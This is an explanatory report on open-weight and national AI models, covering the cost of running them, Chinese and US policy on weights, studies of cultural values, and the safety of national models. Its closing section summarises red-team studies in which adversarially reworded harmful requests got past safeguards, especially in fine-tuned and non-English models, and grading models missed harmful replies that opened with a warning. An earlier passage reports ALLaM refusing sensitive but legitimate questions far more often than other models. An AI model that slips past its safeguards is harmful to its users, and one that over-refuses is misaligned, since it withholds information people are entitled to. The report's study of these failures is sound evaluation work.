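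Finally, Raschka counts only closed models that the public can use, and he notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. This is the right comparison for the ministry, because it couldn't have bought an unreleased model. But the comparison leaves out the restricted Mythos models, which a hospital might want for testing its defences. In AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the two models did about equally well on three new cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. Both the hospital and criminals could download a similar model five months after Anthropic released Mythos 5 to its chosen partners.

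### What does a lag of four months cost?

Mozilla's estimate gives some idea. It relies on data from METR, a research group that measures models by the length of the tasks they can complete half the time, counting the hours a skilled person would need. For closed models, this length has doubled about every 5.5 months. A lag of 4.4 months therefore means that the best closed model can handle tasks longer by a factor of:

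2^(4.4 / 5.5) = 1.74

Claude Opus 4.6 managed tasks that take a person about 12 hours, so an open model at the same date would manage about seven. Mozilla, which campaigns for open software, concludes that open and closed models are both adequate for tasks under eight hours. That seems fair for an AI tutor, since pupils' questions rarely take a teacher that long to answer.

The newsletter Interconnects describes a similar division of labour, in which closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible and open models then make those tasks much cheaper. People outside the leading countries lose most in fields where being first matters, such as scientific research or cyber defence.

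These indexes are of little use for judging how well a model handles small languages. A model's good score on an English coding test wouldn't have helped SEA-LION's developers judge how well it handled Khmer or Burmese, and a ministry that teaches in Lao would have to compare the models itself.

### Eighteen processors for one model

The largest open-weight models are too big for most institutions to run. *Kimi K3*, the description that Moonshot published with the weights of K3.1 Pro's predecessor, gives the model 2.8 trillion parameters, another word for weights. At 4 bits each, or half a byte, they take up:

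2.8 trillion × 0.5 bytes = 1.4 trillion bytes = 1,400 gigabytes

A common type of AI processor has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the 1,400 gigabytes of weights alone would need 18 processors. In practice the ministry would need more, because Moonshot stored some of the weights at higher precision, which brings the released files to about 1.56 terabytes, and every conversation also takes up memory. According to the hosting company Northflank, Moonshot recommends 64 or more processors for a full service and has not published a minimum.

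Google's Gemma 4 31B, a much smaller open-weight model, has 31 billion weights. Stored at 4 bits each, they take up 15.5 gigabytes, so they fit on a single processor with plenty of room to spare.

K3 costs less to run than its size suggests because it is a "mixture of experts", a model made of many parts that uses only some of them for each token. It has 90 times as many weights as Gemma but uses 104 billion of them for each token, only about 3.4 times as many as Gemma uses. All the parts still have to stay in memory because K3 may use different ones for the next token.

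This affects who can afford it. Suppose the ministry's pupils use the tutor as much as in the earlier example, for a total of 900 billion tokens a year over 1,200 school hours. The rough figures below assume two operations per active weight for each token, the processor speed and $3 hourly price used earlier for training, and processors rented all year.

| | Kimi K3 | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| Processors needed to hold the weights | 18 | 1 |
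| Yearly rent for those processors | $473,000 | $26,000 |
| Processors needed to serve every pupil | About 110 | About 32 |
| Yearly rent for those processors | $2.9 million | $850,000 |

A single school would pay 18 times as much for K3 as for Gemma, while the whole country would pay a little over three times as much, so the larger model is relatively less expensive for larger users. At national scale, K3 would cost well under the $7.5 million a year that the ministry would pay for Claude Opus 4.6, excluding the cost of staff to run K3. The processor counts are rough, because software can avoid some of the work by reusing calculations on repeated text, but processors write text less efficiently than they read it.

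A school that can afford only one processor has to use models that are further behind the frontier. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the best models from a year or less earlier. If that still holds, the school is perhaps a year behind the frontier, while an institution that can run K3.1 Pro is three months behind.

### Who supplies the weights?

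Chinese companies make most of the strongest open-weight models, including Moonshot's Kimi, Z.ai's GLM, DeepSeek's models and Alibaba's Qwen. American alternatives include Ergo, Gemma and OpenAI's GPT-OSS. Many other developers publish weights, but Interconnects describes adoption as "brutally concentrated" in a few developers' models.

Projects that adapt a foreign model have drawn on both countries, and some have changed suppliers.

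| Project | Base model | Country of the base model |
|---|---|---|
| TAIDE (Taiwan) | Llama | United States |
| SEA-LION (Singapore) | Llama, later also Gemma and Qwen | United States and China |
| Rio de Janeiro's city model (Brazil) | Qwen | China |
| Apertus (Switzerland) | None | – |

Rio published its model in June 2026, within days of the US order against Fable 5. Z.ai had released GLM-5.2 the day after the order, under a licence that permits almost any use, and promoted it as a model without borders. Lawfare treats both releases, and one by Japan's Sakana AI, as responses to the order. Rio's city government couldn't have built a model in two days, so the order can have influenced only the timing and marketing of its release.

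Nobody knows how many people use open-weight models, because people who run downloaded copies don't report their use. Download counts are a poor substitute, since one engineer may download the same files many times and another may serve a million people from a single copy. Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025) say in *Beyond DeepSeek* that the wide adoption of Chinese models may change which countries rely on which suppliers, and they urge governments to study actual deployment before acting.

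### Do Chinese weights replace one dependency with another?

Lawfare compares China's open-weight models to the subsidised telephone equipment that Chinese companies sold abroad twenty years ago. The equipment got those companies into markets where customers then found it hard to switch suppliers. Ethiopia came to depend on its network, and needed years and a rival supplier, also Chinese, to regain some bargaining power. On this view, the free weights attract users, who then come to depend on the chips, cloud services and other products needed to run them.

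Nobody can withdraw published weights. Unlike a telephone network, which needs spare parts and repairs from its maker, a copy of Kimi K3 will work the same way in ten years if someone still has processors to run it. Although K3 is a Chinese model, it can run on chips from the American companies Nvidia and AMD, so a country that adopts it today may depend more on the United States than on China for hardware.

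The comparison with telephone equipment could become much closer if future models run best on Chinese chips, because a country that adopts those models may end up buying the chips too. Cheung and Wang (2026) argue in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* that one reason Beijing supports open weights is that they give Chinese chipmakers a model to design for.

How much a country depends on its supplier is largely a matter of how hard it would be to switch. The SEA-LION team has switched between Llama, Gemma and Qwen, so switching is possible for a capable team. The team can reuse its training texts and local preference data with a new base model, but it has to repeat the training and testing. A ministry that never collected such data, or that bought its model, cloud and support from one company, would find switching much harder.

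The more serious dependency is on future releases. If every developer stopped publishing weights, today's three-month lag would grow to fifteen months in a year. If only the Chinese companies stopped, users could fall back on Ergo, which is currently about three months behind K3.1 Pro. That loss is tolerable as long as American companies keep publishing.

### China considers restricting its models

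In early July 2026 China's commerce ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their most advanced models. The options included barring public release, according to a Reuters report cited by CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank. On 17 July President Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai that countries should encourage open source, which some observers took as a promise that the releases would continue. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) points out that Xi also called for AI to be secure and controllable, and argues that Beijing had not yet decided how to balance the two aims.

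Cheung and Wang expect a three-tier compromise. Companies could release basic models freely, frontier models would need a security review, and the most sensitive ones would stay in China. In *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier*, Fedasiuk (2026) predicts that China's most powerful models are unlikely to remain freely downloadable. The forecasts are compatible, and under either one the ministry would still have plenty of models good enough for a tutor.

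On 16 October China's commerce and science ministries published a draft that would add 40 technologies to the country's export control list, 23 of them related to AI. It would prohibit the export of 14 and restrict the other 26, which companies could export only with permission. According to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), the prohibited entries include the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and of AI agents that serve defence or central government work. The state-run paper quotes analysts who say that companies will still be able to export restricted technologies if they follow the rules. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) reports the official position that the revision is routine and targets no particular country.

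China's draft controls on AI technologies distinguish between transferring a technology and providing access to a service, according to EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026). They would exempt API access and technology that is already public, and simplify licensing for open-source exports. Models that people have already downloaded would therefore be unaffected. A new model's weights are neither a service nor public before their release, so the developer would presumably still need a licence to publish them, even if the licensing process is simpler.

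The draft could make it harder for users abroad to get the kind of access that nobody can take back, while leaving alone the kind that a supplier can cut off at any moment. This is the reverse of what those users would want, but it makes sense for Beijing, which can't withdraw the first kind once users have it.

Introducing its analysis, *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, CNAS called the draft a potential shift in China's long support for open-weight models. Developers have so far kept publishing weights. Moonshot released K3.1 Pro's on 4 November, during the public consultation, perhaps because it expected no trouble or because it wanted to publish before the rules changed. The consultation closed on 15 November, and no final list seems to have appeared by early December.

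### Washington debates a ban

Kimi K3 caused alarm in Washington in July 2026 because it performed almost as well as the best American models. Fedasiuk (2026) writes in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* that its release raised a year's worth of unresolved policy debates in a single news cycle. Moonshot, the model's developer, was accused of relying on distillation from American models. According to press reports, some officials considered banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models.

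Technology companies objected quickly. *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, a joint letter of 24 July 2026, compares open weights to open-source software, which now runs most of the internet and many US military systems. Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft, IBM and more than twenty others signed it, and OpenAI joined days later, according to CEPA, another Washington think tank. The signatories ask policymakers to distinguish distillation, which every major developer uses, from unlawful copying, and to address the copying with narrower rules.

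The signatories have commercial reasons for this position. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model, and Microsoft rents out computers to run them on. Anthropic, which sells closed models, was suspected of wanting a ban to protect its business. It replied that it had never advocated one, and called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". Companies with different interests all opposed a general ban, though Anthropic's qualification leaves room for restricting the most dangerous models.

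In September, Mozilla wrote that Washington had "debated a ban and declined it". But in November, Meyers (2026) was still asking in *Where the Weight Lies* what a ban would look like and whether the government could implement one. Cheung and Wang think the United States has no legal tools for regulating weights once they are public. Controls on American developers could work better, because the government can act before they publish the weights.

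A ban on American companies' use of Chinese models would not apply to a foreign education ministry, but it would probably still cause the ministry problems. American cloud companies would presumably have to stop hosting the models, and Hugging Face, the American site where many developers download weights, might have to remove them. Copies on other sites and on the ministry's own disks would keep working. Storing Kimi K3's 1.56 terabytes of weights costs very little compared with running the model, so a ministry worried about the American or Chinese government could save a copy now and rent processors only if it needed them.

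## Do national models match their citizens' values better?

Little evidence supports the argument's fourth premise, that a domestic model would match its users' values better. On tests of local knowledge, the strongest American models have usually beaten national ones, although recent Korean models do very well in Korean. Researchers have rarely measured national models' values directly, and the few results are mixed. A country may still have good reasons to build its own model, but most have little to do with values.

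### What countries are building

National programmes differ in who runs them and in how much of the model is domestic.

| Programme | Led by | Base model | What its developers want it to reflect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus (Switzerland) | Public universities and the national supercomputing centre | None | Swiss constitutional values, written down in a charter |
| SEA-LION (Singapore) | AI Singapore, a national programme | Qwen, for a recent version | The languages and cultures of South-East Asia |
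| TAIDE (Taiwan) | The government | Llama | Taiwanese usage, learned from government and media text |
| Solar Open 2 (South Korea) | Upstage, a private company | None | Korean norms and Korean office work |

Other governments have similar projects. India's BharatGen emphasizes Indian data and the country's many languages. The Saudi Data and AI Authority, a state body, started the ALLaM family of Arabic models, according to *UI-Level Evaluation of ALLaM 34B* (2025). South Korea's science ministry has called for proposals for a "Sovereign AI foundation model project". *K-BrowseComp* (2026), a test of web-browsing agents in Korean, cites it alongside LG's model K-EXAONE.

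Many of these models are built on foreign ones. Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, tested both Swallow, a Japanese model built on OpenAI's GPT-OSS, and a version of SEA-LION built on Alibaba's Qwen. As with TAIDE, if these models matched local values well, that would also be a success for adapting foreign models.

### How Apertus got its charter

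*Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes the "Swiss AI Charter" that developers used to give the Apertus model its values. They wrote the charter with Swiss constitutional values such as neutrality, federalism and consensus-building in mind. It has eleven articles, each with three to nine numbered clauses. One article requires that humans keep ultimate control and rules out any form of self-preservation or power-seeking by the AI. Others cover accuracy, courtesy, preventing harm, professional advice and group decisions.

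The team then surveyed 163 Swiss residents, about 88 per cent of whom passed an attention check. Participants rated how far a chatbot should follow each article. Excluding neutral answers, 97.3 per cent approved of each article on average. The least popular article, under which the model should educate people without giving licensed professional advice, had 92.6 per cent approval. The developers concluded that the charter captures shared Swiss values.

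The survey shows that Swiss residents accept the charter, but not that the charter is especially Swiss. The team surveyed only Swiss residents, and people in Seoul or Nairobi would probably also want a chatbot to use verified facts and refuse harmful requests. Participants ranked the article on facts and sound reasoning as the most important by a wide margin. They placed collective decision-making, arguably the most Swiss of the eleven articles, among the lower-ranked ones.

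The developers trained the charter into Apertus mainly through questions on which people's ideologies lead them to different answers:

1. They used Qwen3-32B, an Alibaba model, to separate these questions from technical and factual ones. The sorting agreed with volunteers' labels 73 per cent of the time, although the volunteers themselves were unanimous on only 52 per cent of the questions. With additions from other datasets, the team had 72,698 controversial prompts.
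2. Five Llama and Qwen models wrote answers, sometimes in the role of various characters and sometimes in a role based on the charter. Apertus wrote ten more answers to each prompt.
3. Qwen3-32B received the full charter and scored each answer from 1 to 9 for how well it followed the principles. It then compared the five best answers in pairs.
4. The team trained Apertus to make the high-scoring answers more likely.

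The last step used a method called Quantile Reward Policy Optimization. Like the preference training described earlier, it compares the model in training, π_θ, with a fixed earlier version, π_ref. But it uses an answer's rank instead of a choice between two answers. For a single answer y to a prompt x, the loss is:

L = ( R − β log Z − β log( π_θ(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) )², where Z = β( e^(1/β) − 1 )

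R is the share of Apertus's ten original answers that score no higher than y, so an answer that scores higher than all ten has an R of 1. Z scales the target probabilities so that they sum to 1. The loss reaches zero when training has multiplied the answer's probability by e^(R/β) / Z.

The team divided β by the length of each answer, which gave an average of about 0.03. At that value, the target is for a top answer to become 33 times as likely as before, an answer with an R of 0.9 to become 1.2 times as likely, and one in the middle to become about 500,000 times less likely. An answer of typical length has about 170 tokens, so that last drop makes each token roughly 8 per cent less likely on average.

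A Chinese model therefore scored how well answers followed a Swiss charter. This probably matters little when an answer is rude or plainly wrong. But when the charter is vague, for example about what neutrality requires in an answer about Taiwan, Qwen's own leanings may determine the score. The developers checked the judge by having Qwen make good answers progressively worse and testing whether the scores fell accordingly. This check can't show whether Swiss people would have ranked the answers in the same order.

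Apertus also scored lower than some foreign models on its own team's test of Swiss regional knowledge. The version with 70 billion weights scored 60.2 per cent before post-training, compared with 68.6 per cent for Llama 3.1 70B and 72.7 per cent for Qwen2.5 72B. The Swiss team used only openly available data and left out websites whose owners had opted out of AI training, which may explain part of the gap.

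### Ten models sit exams in six languages

Nvidia's Jensen Huang told a government summit in 2024 that sovereign AI "codifies your culture, your society's intelligence, your common sense, your history". In *Assessing Socio-Cultural Alignment and Technical Safety of Sovereign LLMs*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2025) quote this remark and test the idea behind it. They compared two American models, GPT-4o and Llama 3, with eight that domestic companies or institutes had developed as national alternatives. Their definition of a sovereign model is broad enough to include France's Mistral and China's Qwen.

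For each language, the researchers collected 100 to 227 multiple-choice questions from sources such as citizenship tests, school exams and civil-service exams. One Korean question asks which of four festivals was not a major holiday under the Joseon dynasty. The researchers ran each test five times on each model. The table shows the percentage of correct answers in each national model's target language.

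| Language | National model | Its score | GPT-4o | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | Mistral-123B | 95.24 | 98.10 | 81.90 |
| Chinese | Qwen2-72B | 85.32 | 81.65 | 45.87 |
| Korean | HyperClovaX | 71.72 | 87.59 | 37.93 |
| Korean | Exaone3-7.8B | 44.83 | 87.59 | 37.93 |
| Thai | Typhoon-Llama3-8B | 45.82 | 72.69 | 47.14 |
| Norwegian | Nordic-Llama3-8B | 61.39 | 95.05 | 62.38 |

GPT-4o beat the national model in every language except Chinese. Typhoon and Nordic-Llama scored slightly below Llama 3 8B, the model their developers had trained further to make them. The gaps were only about three questions in Thai and one in Norwegian, so the extra training probably didn't harm the models' local knowledge, but it didn't measurably improve it either. The Swedish institute that made Nordic-Llama was aiming at the Nordic languages in general, not just Norwegian.

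Korean training seems to have helped. HyperClovaX, from the Korean company Naver, scored 16 points below GPT-4o but above the large French and Chinese models, Mistral and Qwen, which scored 57.24 and 55.86. LG's Exaone was the best of the small models in Korean. A country whose alternatives are Mistral and Qwen could therefore gain something from its own model, at least if it has a company like Naver.

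Fifteen native speakers then rated the models' writing from 1 to 5 without knowing which model had produced it. In one task, the models answered practical questions about local customs, such as how a business visitor to Thailand can avoid touching people inappropriately. For cultural fit, GPT-4o scored 4.8 in Korean against HyperClovaX's 4.3, 4.0 in Thai against Typhoon's 3.0, and 5.0 in Norwegian against Nordic-Llama's 1.8.

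In the other task, the models continued a passage from a well-known novel, such as Mo Yan's *Red Sorghum* for Chinese. HyperClovaX beat GPT-4o on cultural fit in Korean, by 4.7 to 4.3. But the six languages shared fifteen raters, only two or three for each, so one person giving one extra point could account for that lead. HyperClovaX also tied with GPT-4o on the Norwegian story, at 4.5 each, which suggests that general writing ability influenced the scores.

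These results are old, since GPT-4o and its competitors date from 2024 or earlier. The models also differed greatly in size. This is a serious flaw in testing whether local training helps, because a small model with local training may score lower than a much larger one without it. The size gap matters less to a Thai user, who has to choose between the models as they are.

The larger problem for the fourth premise is that the exams measured knowledge. A model can know every Joseon holiday and still give advice that most Koreans would find offensive. The raters' scores for cultural fit come closer to values, but the questions were mostly about customs, taboos and food. (Chae and colleagues also tested how easily people could trick the models into giving harmful answers, and several national models did badly.)

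### Newer Korean models

Korean developers have improved their models since then. Naver's *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) reports that a newer model outperformed its competitors on Korea-centred tests, including the country's university entrance exam and questions on its culture, geography and history. Upstage's *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) reports that Solar Open 2 averaged 85.4 on Korean tests, up from 67.0 for the previous version. It was also the best model Upstage measured at producing office documents in Korean, a task on which the previous version scored only 3.4. Both companies ran their own tests, and most of these again measure knowledge or skill.

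One of Upstage's tests does concern values. It was a blind comparison of the company's Solar Open 2 with DeepSeek-V4-Flash on 835 turns of Korean conversation, and Solar Open 2 won by the widest margins on alignment, honesty and safety. The developers say this is because the right answer on these points depends on the culture. A model has to judge which perspective to take on a contested Korean issue and which requests count as harmful under Korean norms. They argue that a model can be fluent in Korean and still approach such questions from a foreign point of view.

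This is some of the best evidence for the fourth premise, because it comes from conversations and covers the kind of judgement that advocates of national models care about. But DeepSeek-V4-Flash was the only competitor, and a lead over one Chinese model doesn't establish a lead over GPT or Claude. It is also hard to separate values from general quality when people compare answers. Yao and colleagues examined users' comments explaining their choices in PRISM, an older set of rated conversations, using only the conversations about values or controversial topics. Agreement with values came up in 11.4 per cent of the comments, and helpfulness in 55.7 per cent.

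### Tests of the values themselves

Two comparisons of American and Chinese models support the premise. *The Cultural Gene of Large Language Models* (2025) compares GPT-4 with Baidu's Ernie Bot on individualism and acceptance of unequal power, and reports that each model leans towards its home culture. *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (2026) reaches the same conclusion using models' responses to debate statements, and finds that changing the language of the prompt generally made no significant difference. But the United States and China have more text and stronger developers than any other country, so these results may not hold for a country like Thailand.

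It doesn't always hold for China either. Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026), in *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, tested Google's Gemma, a Chinese Qwen model and Bielik, from a Polish consortium. They told each model to answer as a person of a given country, sex, age and education, and asked how important God was in that person's life, from 1 to 10. They asked this 100 times for each of 63 profiles and compared the answers with those of similar people in the World Values Survey. The survey's latest wave did not cover Poland, so they used Slovakia as a rough stand-in.

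Their measure is the Wasserstein distance, which adds up the gaps between two cumulative distributions:

W = |F(1) − G(1)| + |F(2) − G(2)| + … + |F(9) − G(9)|

F(k) is the share of people who answer k or lower, and G(k) is the same share for the model. The result is how many points, on average, the model's answers would have to move to reproduce the people's. The paper divides this by 9 to get a score between 0 and 1. The table converts the scores back into points, and a lower number means a closer match.

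| Model | China | Slovakia | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bielik 11B (Poland) | 1.6 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| Gemma 3 12B (United States) | 1.8 | 2.8 | 2.6 |
| Qwen3 4B (China) | 3.9 | 2.6 | 3.1 |

Qwen and the Chinese respondents were the worst match in the table. More than half of those respondents chose 1, the lowest score for God's importance, but Qwen mostly gave high numbers. Bielik was closer to the Slovaks than either foreign model was, as the fourth premise predicts. But it was also the closest to the Chinese respondents and about as close as Gemma to the Americans, so it may simply be better at this task.

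A single question about religion is limited evidence, and Qwen was by far the smallest of the three models. The paper is also inconsistent. Czolgowski and Iyasele say Gemma answers 7 for nearly everyone, including the Chinese, but that would put it at least four points away from the Chinese average of 2.8.

Arab countries offer a broader test, because several governments there have backed Arabic models. *The Alignment Veto* (Zahraei, Tur and colleagues, 2025) compared 26 models' answers with opinion surveys from 16 countries in the Middle East and North Africa. Five of the models specialise in Arabic, including Saudi Arabia's ALLaM, Qatar's Fanar and the UAE's Jais. To score each question, the study takes the gap between the model's answer and the country's average, divides it by the range of the scale, and subtracts the result from 1. If a country averages 2 on a scale from 1 to 4 and the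 model answers 3, the score is 1 − ⅓, or 0.67.

On the 29 most sensitive questions, about subjects such as gender equality, domestic violence, homosexuality and religious tolerance, GPT-5 matched the surveys best of all 26 models. It also refused these questions hardly more often than harmless ones. ALLaM refused sensitive questions 37.6 percentage points more often than harmless ones, the largest difference of any model. The average difference for models with full post-training was 11.5 points. A Saudi who wants to discuss such a subject might therefore find GPT-5 more useful than ALLaM, the model her own government started.

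ALLaM did better at telling Arab countries apart. When the researchers asked their questions in Arabic, the models on average gave the same answer for all fourteen Arabic-speaking countries 66.5 per cent of the time, while ALLaM did so only 22.6 per cent of the time. ALLaM seems to have learned some real differences between Arab societies from its training on Arabic. But almost every model, including the Arabic ones, matched the surveys less well in the local language than in English.

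GPT-5 is presumably far larger than the Arabic models, which have between 2 billion and 32 billion weights. As with the exams, this difference in size limits what we can learn about local training from the comparison, but it can still help users choose a model.

Yao and colleagues collected better data on people than most earlier studies had. They recruited 924 participants in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore, who filled in questionnaires about their values and then wrote answers to realistic dilemmas. They compared the participants with leading general models, with five Japanese, Korean and Singaporean models, and with versions of Qwen they had fine-tuned for each country. Telling the models to answer as members of the culture brought all three groups of models closer to the participants on the main values questionnaire. But a substantial gap remained for each group, and a random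 fraction of the participants represented the full sample better than the models did.

The study's data also casts doubt on questionnaires in general. Participants' questionnaire answers predicted which of two values they would put first in a concrete dilemma only about 53 per cent of the time, barely better than chance. Their priorities changed with the subject: they gave conformity more weight than independence on law and social justice, but gave independence about three times as much weight as conformity on personal life choices. A national model could therefore match its country perfectly on an opinion survey and still give advice that the country's citizens dislike.

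### Who chooses the values?

Someone has to decide what a national model's values should be. In Switzerland, researchers wrote the charter and residents approved it. This is a fairly weak form of consultation, because nobody asked the residents what they would have written. The team plans to open the charter to other institutions and communities. In South Korea, Upstage's staff have to judge what counts as harmful "under Korean norms", and customers who disagree can choose a competitor.

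China's government gives its developers much less freedom. Ernie Bot has to follow its content rules, and in Pan and Xu's tests it refused questions about Chinese politics far more often than American models did. Yet *The Cultural Gene of Large Language Models* reports that Ernie Bot matches Chinese cultural norms on individualism and power. A model can reflect its users' attitudes to family and work and still refuse to discuss their government. For a Chinese user who wants to discuss it, a foreign model is the better match, even if its cultural norms are American.

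State direction is not always censorship, since an elected government may reasonably want a school tutor to follow the national curriculum. But once a ministry can set a model's values, citizens may have trouble telling which of its answers reflect public opinion and which reflect the ministry's wishes. Apertus's developers published their charter, training data and code, so outsiders can at least check what they did.

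Even in a sincere consultation, people can be asked the wrong question, because their own values may differ from their community's expectations. Yao and colleagues had participants answer each dilemma twice, once for their community and once for themselves. Asked whether a person should stay in the background, one Singaporean put modesty first when answering for the community, but put rewarding competence first and left out modesty when answering personally.

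Models role-playing a country's citizens were almost always closer to what people thought their community expected than to what they themselves believed. A government that asks a committee to define the nation's values might well also end up with a model more traditional than its users.

### People whom a national model may fit badly

A national model that fits the average citizen can still fit many citizens badly. In the data collected by Yao and colleagues, the typical difference in values between demographic groups in the same country was 0.306 points on a six-point scale, nearly as large as the 0.354 between countries. Models imitating Singaporeans matched the values of the Chinese, Malay and Indian communities better than those of smaller ones such as Eurasians. Across the four countries, models tended to match people under 45 better than older people.

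Regional models face a similar difficulty on a larger scale. Developers market ALLaM and Fanar as fitting Arab culture, but *LLM Alignment for the Arabs* (2025) questions whether there is a single Arab culture, citing the region's many dialects as one sign of its variety.

Averages can also hide a division within a model. Earlier work by the *GYROval* team found that Russia's YandexGPT and GigaChat made clearly individualist choices in some situations and clearly collectivist ones in others. The team connects this with a theory that Russian society has two coexisting cultures. If that is right, an average score would make both the country and the models look moderate when neither is.

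The risk is greatest for people whose safety depends on disagreeing with the majority. On the sensitive questions Zahraei and colleagues used, a model scores higher when its answers are closer to the national average. In a country where many people tolerate domestic violence, a better score could mean worse advice for a woman who asks whether her husband is allowed to hit her. A gay teenager there might also be better off with a foreign model whose values most of his neighbours reject.

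Minorities don't always do better with foreign models. Romansh, Switzerland's fourth national language, has about 60,000 speakers and six main written varieties, so a foreign company has little commercial reason to support it. The Apertus team collected 46,923 Romansh training examples, including translations, idioms and exercises in telling the varieties apart. It did this because a Swiss institution was in charge and Romansh has official status. A government that sees a minority language as a threat would be unlikely to fund similar work.

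### Is it worth the money?

If the education ministry only wants a tutor that fits its country's values, training a model from scratch is a poor first choice. At the $3 per chip-hour used earlier, the computing to train Apertus would cost about $18 million, eighty times the upper estimate for collecting 50,000 comparisons from local raters. The ministry would also need local raters if it trained its own model.

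Adapting a foreign model is much cheaper, but it may not work either. Yao and colleagues fine-tuned versions of Qwen for each country, and these also fell short of matching real people. Czolgowski and Iyasele trained Bielik on 1,180 survey answers from the five groups of Americans that it had matched worst, which took less than 15 minutes on one chip. Its distance from those groups fell by 16.8 per cent, even though the training had left out all questions on religion. But the groups that it matched worst were now all elderly Chinese people. A ministry serving one country might accept that, but it would still have to check that the training hadn't improved the match for one region or age group while worsening it for another.

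The other reasons for building a model are stronger, and one of them is language. Solar Open 2's developers attribute its good results partly to a tokenizer designed for Korean. Such a tokenizer splits Korean text into fewer pieces, called tokens, which makes the model cheaper to run because the cost of a reply depends on the number of tokens. Developers who adapt a foreign model usually keep its tokenizer, so a country whose language it splits into many small pieces has a practical reason to train its own model.

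Another reason to build a national model is the skill people gain from the work. About a hundred people worked on or advised the Apertus project, and some of them now know how to keep a training run going on 4,096 chips. They could also help a government test foreign models before buying them. If Chinese and American companies stopped publishing weights, a country with such a team could make its own next version, though probably a weaker one. A country without one would have to keep using the models it had already downloaded.

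Some of these benefits don't require every country to train its own model. The Apertus team released its Romansh examples for anyone to use, so an American or Chinese company could add them to its own training data. The team also trained on text in 1,811 languages and published several thousand examples in African languages. A developer in Malawi can inspect and reuse Apertus's training data even though it is a foreign model.

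## How does uneven access affect safety?

Uneven access can make AI less safe, but the evidence is much stronger for some harms than for others. Researchers have measured weak safeguards in national models and, to a lesser extent, in languages other than English. Officials without access to the strongest hacking models have described a serious risk to their banks, but not an actual loss. Countries might respond to cut-offs by building their own frontier models with too few people working on safety, but this is still conjecture. Limited access can also protect people for a time, including those without access.

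### What adaptation does to safeguards

A country that can't find a suitable foreign model may adapt an existing one, and the adapted model may have weaker safeguards than the original. Chae and colleagues tested for weaker safeguards as well as for local knowledge. They chose ten harmful requests, two on each of five subjects: crime, exploitation or abuse, hate speech, self-harm or dangerous advice, and sensitive history. They gave each model 75 adversarial versions of each request, for a total of 750 answers per model.

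Llama 3 8B failed 15.6 per cent of the time, or 117 times out of 750. Models from smaller companies, which have many users at home but few abroad, failed between 32.2 and 73.6 per cent of the time. Typhoon and Nordic-Llama, the two models built on Llama 3 8B, failed about two to three times as often as Llama itself. These two results are the most informative because differences in size, which complicated the exam results, can't explain them.

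Training on Thai or Nordic text may have eroded Llama's safeguards, or the developers may have started from a version without safeguards and added few of their own. Chae and colleagues note that neither model has documented safety measures. In either case, the developers would need to do safety training after the local-language training and then test the result.

These figures are a warning about national models in general but a poor guide to any current one. The study used a single test method, the models are now old, and the 750 prompts were variations on ten requests, so they reveal less than 750 different requests would. Sensitive history is also partly a matter of values, so a failure on that topic may be less dangerous than one on self-harm. But some models had weak defences even against requests without adversarial wording, so ordinary users could get harmful answers by accident.

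A small model from 2024 probably contains too little information to help much with a serious attack. It is more likely to harm its own users, such as a pupil who asks the education ministry's tutor about self-harm. Uneven access is only part of the cause, since a country with access to every foreign model might still adapt one to its language and weaken the safeguards in the same way.

### Safeguards in other languages

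The same model can also give some users weaker protection than others. Safety training can be less effective outside English, particularly in languages with little training text, according to *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading developers.

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports a joint test of two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. AI safety institutes and government offices from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom took part. They gave the models up to 699 prompts in each language, covering privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and attempts to get round the models' safeguards.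 Human reviewers judged whether each answer was relevant and safe.

One model gave acceptable answers 85.1 per cent of the time on average and the other 73.7 per cent. The institutes did not reveal which was which. For both models, every language came within about 10 to 15 per cent of the English result, so the choice of model mattered about as much as the choice of language. The choice of model could matter more in Swahili, where the two differed by up to 31 percentage points on some types of harm. A ministry whose schools teach in Swahili would therefore have good reason to test several models before choosing one.

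Some results were much worse than these averages. On adversarial prompts, at least one model gave acceptable answers only about half the time in Japanese, Korean and Swahili. Japanese and Korean have plenty of online text and many paying customers, so a lack of text or customers can't fully explain weak safeguards. English wasn't always the safest language. On privacy, English scored about 8 points below the top-scoring language for one model and about 14 points below for the other.

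Developers may not notice these failures if they use another model to grade answers. In the joint test, the grading model's ratings differed from those of human reviewers on 18.9 per cent of Japanese answers and 15.0 per cent of Telugu ones. The most common reason was that an answer opened with a warning but then gave harmful help. One prompt was about running a DNA test on a lock of a named man's hair. The reply gave practical advice and a note about the law. The grading model accepted this reply, but the human reviewer did not. A developer without Telugu-speaking staff would be unlikely to catch such mistakes.

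Some poor answers were more useless than dangerous. When a prompt in Telugu asked about a Japanese man's family, one model produced mostly incomprehensible text about a film star. Local reviewers also found faults in the test itself. Canada's reviewers, for example, pointed out that a prompt about copying T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* made little sense because the poem is out of copyright in Canada.

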